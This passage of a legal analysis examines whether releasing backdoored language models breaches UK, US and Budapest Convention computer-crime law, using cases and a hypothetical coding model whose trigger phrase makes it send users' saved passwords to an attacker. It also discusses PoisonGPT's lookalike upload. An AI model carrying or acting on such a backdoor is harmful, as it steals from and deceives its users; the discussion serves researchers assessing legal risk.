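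The CyberUp Campaign, an industry group that wants the Act reformed, argued in *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) that only a change in the law, not guidance, would give researchers the assurance they need. A researcher can also suffer from an investigation that never leads to a charge. In Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*, Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, described how police came to his door after mistakenly connecting his research with the 2017 WannaCry attack.

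### What "likely" could mean for a public download

The word "likely" is particularly hard to apply to a file that anyone can download. Suppose 2,000 people download a backdoored model and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing it. Misuse of any particular copy is very unlikely. But if the downloaders act independently, the chance that at least one of them misuses it is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

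or about 86%. Under one reading of subsection (2), the article is the copy that each person receives, and the researcher believes that almost all copies will be used properly. Under the other, the article is the model as released, and misuse by somebody is likely. The statute's wording allows either reading. The first seems fairer, because under the second almost any popular security tool would qualify, but no court appears to have chosen between them for this kind of release.

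The calculation also matters only if the researcher believed something close to its result. Courts usually infer belief from what people wrote and did, so a paper's ethics statement could become evidence. Several of the backdoor papers from 2025 and 2026 cite "risk of misuse" as their reason for withholding files. Admitting a risk is closer to suspicion than to belief, but a researcher who does so and releases the files anyway would be wise to record why they expect misuse to be unlikely.

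### Are weights and triggers "articles"?

There is a strong case that model weights are an "article". Subsection (4) defines the term as including "any program or data held in electronic form", and weights are electronic data, even though they contain no program code in the ordinary sense. So are adapters, poisoned datasets and trigger configuration files. The CPS guidance mistakenly says that the Act doesn't define "article" and uses a definition from fraud law instead, but that definition has the same wording, so the mistake makes no difference here.

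The first argument against applying this definition to model weights is that, read literally, it would also cover a PDF of a research paper, or an email describing one. The CPS explains that the offence was a response to the market in malware and "hacker tools", and weights are unlike most such tools because they do nothing until someone loads them into other software and gives the model a task. A defendant could argue that Parliament meant things an offender can use, not every file containing relevant knowledge. Courts are reluctant to extend criminal offences when there is real doubt, and the Human Rights Act 1998 requires them to read legislation compatibly with freedom of expression as far as they can.

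That argument is weak for finished weights, because an ordinary exploit also does nothing until someone runs it, and few people would doubt that an exploit is an article. The section's structure suggests a better reading, in which the definition is wide and intent and belief limit the offence.

The argument is stronger for a trigger, whose usefulness depends on whether anyone is running the backdoored model. A stranger can't use the trigger to commit an offence if the only copy of the model is on the researcher's own computer, but if thousands of people have installed it, the trigger works much like a stolen password. A full trigger configuration can also help someone rebuild the backdoor, so it might "assist" an offence even when no copy of the model is in use.

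This creates a problem for a researcher who finds somebody else's backdoored model on a hub. Publishing the trigger lets users test their copies, but it may also show attackers how to activate the backdoor. Subsection (2) has no exception for good motives, so a researcher who believed that attackers would probably use the trigger could commit the offence while trying to warn the public. A prosecution seems very unlikely, and the researcher can largely avoid the problem by telling the hub first and publishing once it has removed the model and alerted its users.

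### Four releases of one coding model

An invented example shows how much the circumstances of a release matter. A researcher in Manchester fine-tunes two versions of a popular open-weight coding model to behave normally until a rare phrase appears in their input. The phrase makes the inert version add the comment "MARKER" to its code. It makes the harmful version send the user's saved passwords to whatever web address follows the phrase. The researcher labels every file clearly and wants people to use the models to test detectors.

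| Release | Could someone commit an offence with it as it stands? | What the circumstances suggest about belief | Risk under section 3A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert weights, posted openly | Hardly, because the payload only adds a comment | The researcher chose a payload that is useless to criminals | Low |
| Password-leaking weights, posted openly | Yes | The researcher knows what the model does and has no control over who gets it | Substantial, though conviction would still require proof of belief |
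| Password-leaking weights, given to vetted researchers | Yes | The researcher checked who would receive the model and why | Low, if the vetting is genuine |
| A paper alone | Not without building the model first | Most readers want to understand or prevent the attack | Very low, but higher for complete instructions |

If a researcher openly posts weights whose backdoor only produces a stray comment, that comment doesn't give anyone access to a computer or stop one from working. The risk rises if the researcher also publishes the poisoned data, because an attacker can easily swap the payload. Even then, the prosecution would have to prove that the researcher believed such misuse was likely.

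**When password-leaking weights are posted openly**, anyone who knows the phrase can use the model to steal passwords, provided they can find a victim who runs it and get text into its input. A prosecutor would point to that function and to the lack of any control over who downloads the model. The warning label helps show that the researcher didn't intend a crime, which matters under subsection (1). Under subsection (2), the label could also count against the researcher, as evidence that they knew how dangerous the model was.

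The researcher's best defence would be that they honestly expected detector builders to use the model and criminals to ignore it. No attack with backdoored weights has been publicly confirmed, which gives this defence some support. Keeping the phrase secret would also help, but less if the researcher knew that others could recover it from the weights. The researcher's position would be much better if the model sent passwords only to a dead address, because an attacker would have to retrain it to receive them. Chaos Labs' demonstration similarly sent passwords to a dummy address.

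The CPS also tells prosecutors to consider whether fraud charges would fit a case better. Under the Fraud Act 2006, making or supplying an article for use in fraud carries up to ten years in prison, and possessing one carries up to five. A supplier commits the offence only if they intend the article to be used in fraud or know it was designed or adapted for fraud. A researcher would argue that this model was designed for testing detectors, but password theft is close enough to fraud that a prosecutor could ask whether the offence applies.

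**Giving the same weights to vetted researchers** is almost exactly the CPS's example of a closed list. If the researcher releasing them checks each applicant's identity and purpose and makes them agree not to share the files, it is hard to argue that the researcher believed misuse was likely. The recipients are also safe under subsection (3), because they obtain the model to study it. The guidance mentions IT security professionals, but there is no obvious reason to treat a vetted student or machine-learning researcher differently.

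A gate that approves everyone automatically, which is Hugging Face's default, wouldn't offer the same protection. If an approved recipient leaked the weights, that recipient would be the supplier of the leaked copy, and the researcher wouldn't be guilty just because the vetting had failed. But the researcher could be guilty if they kept supplying the model after learning that recipients were passing it to criminals.

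An electronic paper published on its own may legally count as an "article", but most backdoor papers are far less useful to a criminal than a working tool. The researcher can also expect nearly all readers to have lawful aims. Publishing full instructions is somewhat riskier, especially now that AI agents can turn some instructions into working tools. This makes it easier to argue that a paper could "assist" an offence, but the prosecution would still have to prove that the researcher believed such use was likely.

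### Uploading a model under a false name

None of these four releases deceives anyone. Section 3 also matters when a researcher uploads a backdoored model under a false name, as Mithril Security did with PoisonGPT. Unlike someone who installs a clearly labelled model, a person who thinks they are installing the original hasn't agreed to run a backdoored one, so whatever the backdoor does on their computer is more likely to be unauthorised.

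The uploader may still be liable even if the victims chose to download and run the file themselves. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), the High Court accepted that someone with an email account consents to receiving ordinary messages, but not to a flood of messages sent to disrupt the system. Consent to run a coding assistant could have similar limits. Section 3 also treats causing an act as doing it, so the uploader doesn't need to access the victim's computer directly.

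For the harmful version of the Manchester model, the hardest thing to prove would be what the uploader knew and foresaw. Section 3 requires knowledge that the act is unauthorised, but an uploader who realised that the model might damage someone's system and unreasonably took that risk could be reckless. Recklessness is easier to prove than a belief that damage was likely, and the maximum sentence under section 3 is five times as long as under section 3A. If the uploader meant to collect passwords, section 1 would apply too.

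PoisonGPT is a harder case because its only payload was a false fact about the moon. In *Zezev and Yarimaka* (2002), the High Court held that making a computer record the wrong source for information impairs the reliability of its data. A prosecutor might argue that a lookalike account name does this on a model hub. But a hub allows anyone to open an account and upload files, so the prosecutor would first have to show that the upload was unauthorised, perhaps because the hub's rules forbid deception. A court would probably not go this far over one false answer.

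Disguise also weakens a researcher's position with prosecutors. The CPS's public-interest factors include "masquerading as another identity to divert suspicion", and using a misspelled version of another organisation's name looks very much like that.

### Encouraging or assisting an offence

The Serious Crime Act 2007 contains more general offences that could also apply to a release. Section 44 covers an act capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, if the person intends to encourage or assist it. Foreseeing the crime isn't enough to prove that intention. Section 45 applies when the person believes that somebody will commit the crime and that the act will encourage or assist it. Section 46 covers someone who believes that others will commit one or more of several crimes but doesn't know which.

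These offences require more than section 3A(2) does, because the person must believe that a crime *will* happen, not just that one is likely. But they can carry much longer sentences, since the maximum is normally the same as for the crime encouraged or assisted. Assisting a section 3 offence could therefore mean up to ten years in prison, compared with two for supplying an article under section 3A.

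Unlike section 3A, the 2007 Act has a reasonableness defence. Under section 50, defendants are not guilty if they prove that they acted reasonably in the circumstances they knew about or reasonably believed to exist. The court considers how serious the expected crime was and any purpose or authority the defendants claim for their actions. A researcher could point to the need for test models, the choice of payload and the controls on access.

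A researcher who believed that an attack would certainly follow could argue under the 2007 Act that releasing the model was still reasonable, perhaps because defenders urgently needed it. Oddly, that argument is no defence to the lesser charge under section 3A. Prosecutors can consider the researcher's reasons when deciding whether to bring that charge, but a jury would have to consider what the researcher believed, however sensible the release was.

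### Prosecutions so far

No reported section 3A case appears to concern published security research or an AI model. In its summaries of sentencing decisions, the CPS mentions the section only in *R v Martin* (2013). Lewys Martin attacked the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and Kent Police, and targeted two private individuals. The Court of Appeal upheld his two-year sentence for offences under sections 1, 2, 3 and 3A. Because he had pleaded guilty, the case does little to clarify the limits of section 3A.

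Another of the CPS's examples, *R v Mudd* (2018), shows the kind of supplier that prosecutors have pursued, although the CPS lists the convictions under sections 1 and 3. A teenager wrote a program for knocking websites offline, used it himself and sold it to others. The program was used in 1.7 million attacks, and he received 21 months' detention after an appeal. A researcher who gives away a labelled model for testing detectors is very different from both men. The lack of cases involving research suggests that the risk of prosecution is small, but it also leaves researchers with no judgment to rely on.

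### The promised defence for security researchers

Campaigners have pressed for years for a statutory defence to the Act. On 3 December 2025, Security Minister Dan Jarvis said the government was considering one for researchers who "spot and share vulnerabilities", according to CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News*. The government then announced in the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 that it planned to reform the Act through a National Security Bill. The bill would also give the police more powers, including a Cyber Crime Risk Order to control the behaviour of cyber criminals, according to Computer Weekly.

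Ministers have worried that criminals could exploit a broad defence. Science minister Patrick Vallance rejected earlier amendments for this reason in January 2025. Jarvis said in a written answer in February 2026 that any change must not undermine law enforcement's ability to act against cyber criminals (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, published a week after the King's Speech, cites people briefed on the proposals who said the defence would cover only scanning internet-connected systems. They said researchers would have to do the work themselves, without directing others, and stop as soon as they found a flaw, before confirming that it was real.

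Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify for the proposed defence. About 300 people held that accreditation, roughly 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 people working in the sector. Critics called the requirement "pay to play" and said it could exclude academics, hobbyists and people who look for flaws in return for rewards. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, argued it would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The plan also left open whether the defence would cover work by an AI agent.

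The Home Office replied that its bill would "balance supporting legitimate research with protecting national security" and that it was still refining the proposal with the industry, so the details could have changed since May. The critics are right that the reported version would help very few researchers, but a narrow defence would also be harder for criminals to abuse.

The government had not yet introduced the bill in July 2026, when CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* described it as forthcoming. A new government under Andy Burnham took office that summer and had 17 government bills before Parliament by mid-September, according to Ghazi's *What is Before Parliament?* (2026). The National Security (State Threats) Act 2026, which came into force in July, is a separate law about people acting for hostile foreign powers. Announcing or introducing a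 bill doesn't change the law, so anyone relying on the promised reform would need to check its status in Parliament's list of bills.

As reported, the defence wouldn't apply to section 3A, because uploading a model isn't scanning. Broader proposals have also left out section 3A. One amendment proposed during the debates would have protected acts that were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or justified in the public interest, but only from charges under sections 1 and 3.

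A defence to those sections could still help some suppliers indirectly. Section 3A applies only when the expected use of the article is itself an offence. If a new defence made a researcher's use of a tool lawful, supplying the tool for that use would fall outside section 3A. The defence wouldn't help someone who openly posted a password-leaking model and believed that criminals would probably use it.

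The CyberUp Campaign's own proposal would be more useful to people who release models if Parliament extended it to section 3A. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) describes a defence based on four principles: the benefits must outweigh the harms, the researcher must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, and courts would consider the researcher's intent and competence. The campaign points to a 2025 law in Portugal as evidence that governments can protect good-faith researchers.

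Under those principles, the Manchester researcher could justify posting the inert model and giving the harmful one to vetted applicants. Posting the harmful model openly would be much harder to justify, because vetted access would give detector builders nearly the same benefit at far less risk.

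## United States law on publishing a backdoored model

Unlike British law, the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), has no general offence of supplying a tool while believing that others will probably misuse it. The CFAA mainly covers accessing computers without authority and damaging them. Other federal laws cover particular tools, such as devices for secretly intercepting communications. But a researcher who openly publishes a backdoored model, and doesn't want anyone to misuse it, faces less risk under federal criminal law than under British law.

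No court appears to have applied the CFAA to the publication of model weights. The most useful case is from 2008, when a transport authority used the Act to stop three students from giving a conference talk.

### The offences that could reach a release

The CFAA is section 1030 of Title 18 of the US Code. It applies to "protected computers", which in practice means nearly any computer connected to the internet.

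Subsection (a)(5)(A) is the offence most likely to cover a harmful model. It applies to anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and, by doing so, intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization. Prosecutors must prove that the person meant to cause the damage, so foreseeing it isn't enough. The Act also punishes reckless and accidental damage, but only if the person intentionally accessed the computer without authorization.

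"Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Deleting files clearly qualifies. Mada's harmless "Hacked" line might also qualify if a model secretly added it to a stranger's program, because the program would no longer be what its owner intended. Copying a password fits less easily because the definition doesn't mention confidentiality. Prosecutors would more naturally charge that under subsection (a)(2), which covers intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it.

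Intentional damage by transmission carries up to ten years in prison for a first offence if it causes one of several listed harms, such as losses of $5,000 within a year or damage to ten or more computers. Otherwise the maximum is usually one year. Much longer sentences apply if someone is seriously injured or dies.

Subsection (a)(6) is the closest the Act comes to an offence of distributing hacking tools. It prohibits trafficking in "any password or similar information" that allows unauthorized access to a computer. A trigger could arguably count as similar information if companies were already running the backdoored model and the trigger let an outsider into their systems. But the person must act knowingly and with intent to defraud, and a researcher who publishes a trigger as a warning doesn't have that intent. A first offence carries up to one year in prison.

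A person can also be guilty because of what others do. Conspiracy, under subsection (b), requires an agreement to commit one of these offences. The aiding and abetting statute, section 2 of Title 18, treats someone who helps with a federal crime as if they had committed it, provided that they intend the crime to succeed and somebody actually commits it. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected Mexico's claim that gun manufacturers had aided illegal sales by continuing to supply dealers while knowing that some of them sold to traffickers. By the same reasoning, a researcher who expects a few unknown downloaders to misuse a model hasn't aided their crimes.

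### A labelled upload and a disguised one

Suppose the Manchester researcher's password-leaking coding model had come from a laboratory in Boston. The researcher could post it with a plain warning, or under a name that makes people mistake it for the original model.

| Offence | What the person must intend | Open, labelled upload | Disguised upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage by transmission, (a)(5)(A) | To cause damage without authorization | Very unlikely to apply | Likely to apply if the payload does damage and the uploader wants it to |
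| Unauthorized access, (a)(2) | To access a computer without authorization | Doesn't apply, because the researcher enters nobody's computer | May apply if the model sends victims' data to the uploader |
| Password trafficking, (a)(6) | To defraud | Very unlikely to apply | May apply if the uploader sells the trigger to thieves |
| Conspiracy, (b) | To commit an offence with someone else | Doesn't apply without an agreement | Applies only if the uploader has partners |
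| Aiding and abetting, section 2 | To help a crime succeed | Unlikely to apply without evidence that the researcher wanted misuse | May apply if others use the backdoor as the uploader intended |

People who install the labelled model know what it does and have agreed to run it. If a stranger later removes the warning and uploads a copy, the stranger has deceived the victims, and the researcher still didn't intend any damage. The researcher would be in a much worse position if they sent the model to someone who had announced a plan to attack a company, because a prosecutor could argue that the researcher meant to help.

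The disguised upload resembles an ordinary Trojan horse, a harmful program that poses as a useful one. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) reports that courts have already applied (a)(5)(A) to malicious code of that kind. The victim's decision to download the file probably wouldn't give the uploader a defense, since the Act covers anyone who *causes* a transmission.

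Intent would still matter. A researcher who disguised a model to see how many people would download it, while hoping that nobody set off the backdoor, would be reckless but might not have intended damage. The US offence of reckless damage would require proof that the researcher had accessed a victim's computer, though in Britain recklessness could be enough for an offence.

Victims can also sue under the CFAA if they have suffered certain kinds of harm, including losses of at least $5,000 in a year. But they have to prove a violation, and the Act bars claims for the negligent design of software. Someone harmed by a renamed copy would have trouble suing a researcher under the CFAA for mere carelessness, though they might have a claim under state law.

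### *MBTA v. Anderson*: a talk as a "transmission"

The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) runs Boston's subway. In 2008 Zack Anderson, RJ Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found they could forge one of its tickets. They planned to explain their work on 10 August at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. They advertised the talk with the question "Want free subway rides for life?" and promised live demonstrations and several open-source tools, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson* (2014).

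The students met an MBTA detective and an FBI agent on 4 August and left believing that a short report on the flaws would satisfy the MBTA. The MBTA sued them on 8 August, and on Saturday 9 August it asked the weekend duty judge, Douglas Woodlock, for an emergency order.

The students had planned to withhold their method for calculating the checksum on each magnetic ticket, much as a researcher might withhold a trigger. The checksum was a number calculated from the ticket's other data so that machines could detect tampering. The students' lawyer, Jennifer Granick of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the talk would prove they had worked out the calculation but wouldn't reveal it, and that an attacker couldn't forge tickets from the presentation alone.

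In *MBTA v. Anderson, Transcript from Hearing on Aug. 9, 2008*, Woodlock suggested that even incomplete research would show hackers where to concentrate. He also objected to Granick's argument that the material was already widely known but still worth presenting. Researchers who defend a release by saying that it tells attackers nothing new often face the same objection.

Granick said she couldn't see what "transmission" the MBTA was complaining about. Woodlock replied, "It's the talk, right now it's the talk tomorrow." He thought "information" in the Act was broad enough to cover what a speaker tells an audience. He also held that weakening the MBTA's ability to collect fares would count as damage, and said that if anyone used the talk to travel free, the students would be aiding and abetting.

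Granick replied that a transmission had to go to a computer. She also cited a prosecution in which she had represented the defendant. The government had treated telling a messaging service's customers about a security flaw as damage to the service, but conceded on appeal that this was wrong. Woodlock thought the students' case was different because they had advertised free rides.

The judge ordered the students not to provide any information, program, code or command that would materially help someone attack the fare system. They could still attend the conference and say that the system was vulnerable, but they cancelled the talk. The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the MBTA had put enough detail to repeat the attack into its own public court filings.

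### Why a second judge lifted the order

The case then passed to Judge George O'Toole. On 14 August he left the order in place and required the students to give the MBTA some of their materials. In a reply filed on 18 August in *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson et al* (2008), their lawyers argued that the CFAA "does not regulate pure speech". The MBTA wanted the restrictions to last another five months while it fixed the system. By then it accepted that the students could forge the magnetic tickets, though not the newer smartcards.

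O'Toole refused the extension and lifted the order on 19 August. In *MBTA v. Anderson, Transcript from Hearing on August 19, 2008*, he explained that the MBTA was unlikely to prove a violation of the CFAA. He read "to a protected computer" as describing where the transmission must go as well as what it must damage. The statute lists "information" alongside the technical terms "program", "code" and "command", which suggested to him that "information" also meant something sent to a machine. He added that the limited legislative history suggested the provision was aimed at viruses and worms rather than lectures.

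He also doubted that the MBTA had shown the $5,000 loss that its claim required, since nobody knew how many people would forge tickets after hearing the talk. Publicity about the case had also made the remaining harm harder to assess. Even assuming that the students had undisclosed information that might help forgers, he found the claim too weak. He didn't decide whether the First Amendment's protection of speech would have led to the same result.

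The students won in court but did not get to speak at the conference. The MBTA dropped its claims against them that October and later worked with them to improve the system.

O'Toole's reading is persuasive because it fits the wording of the Act better than Woodlock's, but it has limited legal weight. It was a trial judge's spoken ruling on a request for a temporary remedy, and O'Toole called it "not a definitive resolution". Other judges don't have to follow it, and no appeal court reviewed it. His point about losses also matters less in criminal cases because Congress amended the Act the following month. Prosecutors no longer need to show a $5,000 loss to bring a charge, though such a loss can lead to a longer sentence.

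The ruling also helps someone who publishes a paper more than someone who publishes weights. When a user downloads a model, a file is sent to a computer, so the uploader can't rely in the same way on O'Toole's distinction between transmitting ideas to people and transmitting files to computers. A researcher who posted labelled weights would instead have to argue that users had agreed to receive them and that no damage was intended.

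Woodlock gave great weight to the students' advertising and to what he saw as their failure to give the MBTA enough time and information. His order didn't last, but it suggests that announcing a backdoored model as a way to "hack any company" could create evidence of an intention that the technical paper doesn't show.

### Are model weights speech?

If the First Amendment protects weights as speech, the government would have to justify any restriction on publishing them. Most of the arguments come from three appeals court cases about computer code, none of which involved a trained model.

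In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. Two of three judges on the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, agreed that his source code was expression and that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained it. But the court withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and that panel never ruled. The opinion is therefore not binding precedent, though its arguments are still useful.

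*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a stronger precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website, but export rules restricted this. The Sixth Circuit, which covers four states including Ohio, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It also said that courts should consider what the code does. It sent the case back to the trial court without striking down the export rules.

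In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the publisher of a hacker magazine had posted a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The Second Circuit, which covers New York and two neighbouring states, agreed that computer code can be speech. But it upheld an order to take the program down and stop linking to copies elsewhere, because the law was aimed at what the program did, not the ideas it expressed. Of the three cases, this one is the most relevant to a harmful backdoored model, and it gives researchers less support for publishing one than the other two do.

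The argument for extending protection to weights is that researchers use them to communicate. Lasnier and colleagues could study how a trigger works inside Gaperon only because its makers had released the weights, which contain details of a backdoor that no written description conveys. It shouldn't matter that people need software to examine weights, since few people can read a complicated program unaided either.

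However, weights differ from Junger's programs, which a person wrote as text for other programmers to read. A training process produces weights, and nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers. Most people download a model to use it, so a court could reasonably treat weights as closer to a machine than to a book. Even if the court accepted that releasing weights was partly expression, *Corley* suggests the government could still restrict what the weights do.

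Other parts of a demonstration have a stronger claim to free-speech protection than the weights. A paper is plainly speech, training code is source code, and poisoned examples are often ordinary text. But when the payload is inert, the data and code can be riskier to release than the weights, so the files with the strongest free-speech claim aren't always the safest to release.

Granick accepted in the MBTA case that the First Amendment doesn't protect speech that amounts to aiding a crime, but she argued that instructions remain protected unless the speaker intends the audience to use them for an offence. Prosecutors would usually have to prove that intent anyway, so the First Amendment may add little protection for a researcher charged with aiding a crime. It would matter more if Congress or a state tried to ban backdoored models regardless of intent.

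No court appears to have decided whether publishing model weights is protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. That case concerned a model's output, not whether someone may publish the model.

### Research on other people's systems

Siva Kumar and colleagues analyzed how the CFAA applies to eight kinds of attack on machine-learning systems, assuming the researcher was a legitimate user of somebody else's paid service and bound by its terms of use. They concluded that poisoning the service's training data would probably violate (a)(5)(A), because the poisoned inputs would be transmissions that impaired the model's integrity. An attack on the supply chain, such as tampering with a model while someone downloads it, could violate both the damage and the access provisions.

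This analysis still matters to anyone who tests a backdoor on a live system, because planting poisoned examples in a company's training data carries a legal risk that poisoning a private copy of an open-weight model doesn't. But the study doesn't cover whether researchers may publish their own backdoored models.

When Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote, courts disagreed about whether someone "exceeds authorized access" by using a system for a forbidden purpose. The team predicted that the Supreme Court would take the narrower view, and it did in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had accepted money to search a database that he was allowed to use. The Court held that misusing permitted access in this way doesn't violate the access provisions, as The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (2022) explains.

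*Van Buren* reduces the legal risk of testing a model in ways its owner's terms forbid, though the Court left open whether some written terms could still limit access. The ruling doesn't change the damage offence, so the study's conclusion about poisoning still holds. It also doesn't address supplying a tool.

In July 2022, lawyers, researchers and officials met at a workshop to discuss attacks on AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports that most participants saw no need "at this time" to amend hacking laws to cover them. That was reasonable when most of these attacks took place in laboratories and made a model give a wrong answer. Coding agents have since simplified the legal analysis of some backdoors. If a model deletes files or sends out passwords, prosecutors don't have to stretch the concepts of damage and access to cover what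 it did.

### The 2022 policy on good-faith research

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the findings mainly to make such systems or their users safer. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before charging anyone under the Act.

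The policy still appears to be in force. The department has archived its announcement and warns that archived information may be outdated, but CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* treated the policy as current in 2026. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) notes that the policy is in section 9-48.000 of the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for prosecutors. Researchers who want to rely on it should check the latest version there.

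The policy's definition of good-faith research covers *accessing a computer*, but for most backdoor demonstrations, researchers need to know whether they can give the model to other people. They don't need a promise of leniency to train it on their own computers. A prosecutor might be lenient about the release of models for testing a backdoor detector, but the policy doesn't promise that.

It also leaves other legal risks in place. Companies can still sue under the CFAA, and nearly every state has its own computer crime law, as Bradbury wrote in *Infosecurity Magazine*. Some go further than federal law. California's covers anyone who knowingly and without permission helps provide a means of accessing a computer in violation of that law. Bradbury also describes how Missouri's governor threatened a journalist with prosecution for reporting a flaw the journalist had found by viewing a web page's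 source code. The local prosecutor declined to bring the case.

### Copyright rules

Section 1201 of US copyright law prohibits getting around digital locks on copyrighted works. It also prohibits supplying tools for that purpose, so it is closer to Britain's section 3A than anything in the CFAA is. In 2001 the FBI arrested the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov after he spoke at DEF CON about a program that removed the protection from Adobe's electronic books. A jury later acquitted his employer.

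A backdoored copy of an open-weight model normally doesn't bypass a digital lock, so section 1201 wouldn't apply to its release. The section could apply if the model's payload unlocked protected software or if the researcher had bypassed a lock to get the original weights.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks. One already covers good-faith security research. Researchers asked for another to let them test AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour, but the Librarian refused it in October 2024 on the Copyright Office's advice. The Office considered the research important but found that the main obstacle was companies' control over their own platforms, such as their power to suspend accounts, rather than the ban.

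Even a successful request wouldn't have protected the release of a tool, because these exemptions cover only the act of breaking a digital lock. A separate provision, section 1201(j), allows people to distribute tools made solely for authorized security testing. Few American laws expressly protect the distribution of a research tool, but this one is a defence only to the copyright offence, not to liability under the CFAA.

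### Promises from companies

Companies can promise not to sue researchers who test their products. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that AI safety research lacked this protection, and that developers discouraged independent work by implicitly threatening to ban researchers who exposed flaws.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting flaws, introduced a standard promise for AI research that companies can adopt. HackerOne says the promise covers testing such as probing a model's behaviour, looking for unintended outputs and bypassing safety restrictions. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over this work and to support researchers if someone else does, but they still decide which of their systems researchers may test. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's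 policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", which was one reason for creating the promise.

Some companies set their own terms for researchers. IBM's policy (2025) defines good-faith research in almost the same words as the Justice Department, so it too is about accessing a computer. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish flaws but asks them to notify the company first and agree with it on when to publish.

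| Protection | Who must respect it | Testing a system | Distributing a backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Van Buren* | All US courts applying the CFAA | Protects some uses of permitted access | No direct effect |
| 2022 policy | Federal prosecutors | Covers good-faith testing | Not covered |
| Copyright exemption for security research | Courts applying section 1201 | Covers breaking some digital locks | Not covered |
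| HackerOne's AI promise | Companies that adopt it | Covers systems they choose to include | Not covered |
| IBM's policy | IBM | Covers good-faith testing | Not covered |
| First Amendment | Courts and governments | Little help with unauthorized access | Possible protection, but untested for weights |

If a researcher backdoors a company's open-weight model, the company could agree in writing not to object to publication. That would remove one possible claimant, and a record of the discussion would help show that the researcher didn't intend any harm. The agreement couldn't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, or stop a stranger who installs a renamed copy of the model from suing.

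## Tool offences and research exceptions in other countries

Many countries took the wording of their tool offences from the Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Budapest in November 2001. The Cybercrime Convention Committee's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of 2 June 2026. But the parties have written and interpreted their laws differently, so a researcher who posts a harmful model could have a good defence in Germany and a much weaker one in France.

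### The Budapest Convention

The treaty requires each party to create certain offences in its own law, including the tool offences in Article 6. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) prints the article alongside an official commentary.

Article 6 applies to anyone who produces, sells, imports, distributes or otherwise makes available a device or program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" illegal access, illegal interception, data interference or system interference. The person must act intentionally and "without right", and must intend the tool to be used for one of those offences. Possessing a tool with the same intent is also an offence, though a country may require that the person possess a minimum number of tools.

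The commentary defines "making available" as placing a tool online for others to use, and says the term also covers creating or compiling links that help people reach the tool. A researcher who doesn't post a harmful model but links to somebody else's copy has therefore still done one of the listed acts.

The drafters argued at length about dual-use tools, which have both lawful and criminal uses. They thought a ban limited to tools made exclusively for crime would be nearly impossible to enforce, because prosecutors could rarely prove that a tool had no other purpose. They also rejected a ban on every tool that a criminal might use, since liability would then depend entirely on the supplier's state of mind. They compromised on the word "primarily", which, according to the commentary, should exclude most dual-use tools.

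What a backdoored model is primarily designed for can be hard to determine. The password-leaking coding model in the Manchester example exists to test detectors, which a researcher could cite in defence, but a prosecutor could point out that its payload has no function except to steal passwords. Even if the prosecutor won that argument, the Council of Europe's commentary requires direct intent that someone will use the tool for an offence, and a researcher who merely expects some misuse doesn't have that intent. Britain's section 3A(2) goes further than the treaty requires, because a belief that misuse is likely is enough.

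The treaty is also less clear than British law about whether it covers weights. It defines "computer data" broadly and treats a program as one type of data, but Article 6 refers to a "device, including a computer program", not to data in general. A court might treat weights as part of the program that runs them, or as only data.

Article 6 expressly covers one kind of data: passwords, access codes and "similar data" that give access to a computer. The primary-purpose test does not apply to this data. Like the American offence of password trafficking, this part of the article might cover the trigger of a backdoored model already in use, but the person publishing it would still have to intend an offence.

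Under paragraph 2, the article doesn't create liability when someone makes, distributes or possesses a tool for a purpose other than crime, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". Testing and protection are only examples, so research can qualify too. But this exclusion adds little protection, because someone with no criminal purpose would normally lack the required intent anyway.

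Paragraph 3 of Article 6 also lets a country opt out of all these offences except selling, distributing or making available passwords and other access data. American law is close to that minimum, since it punishes trafficking in passwords but has no general tool offence.

### The EU directive

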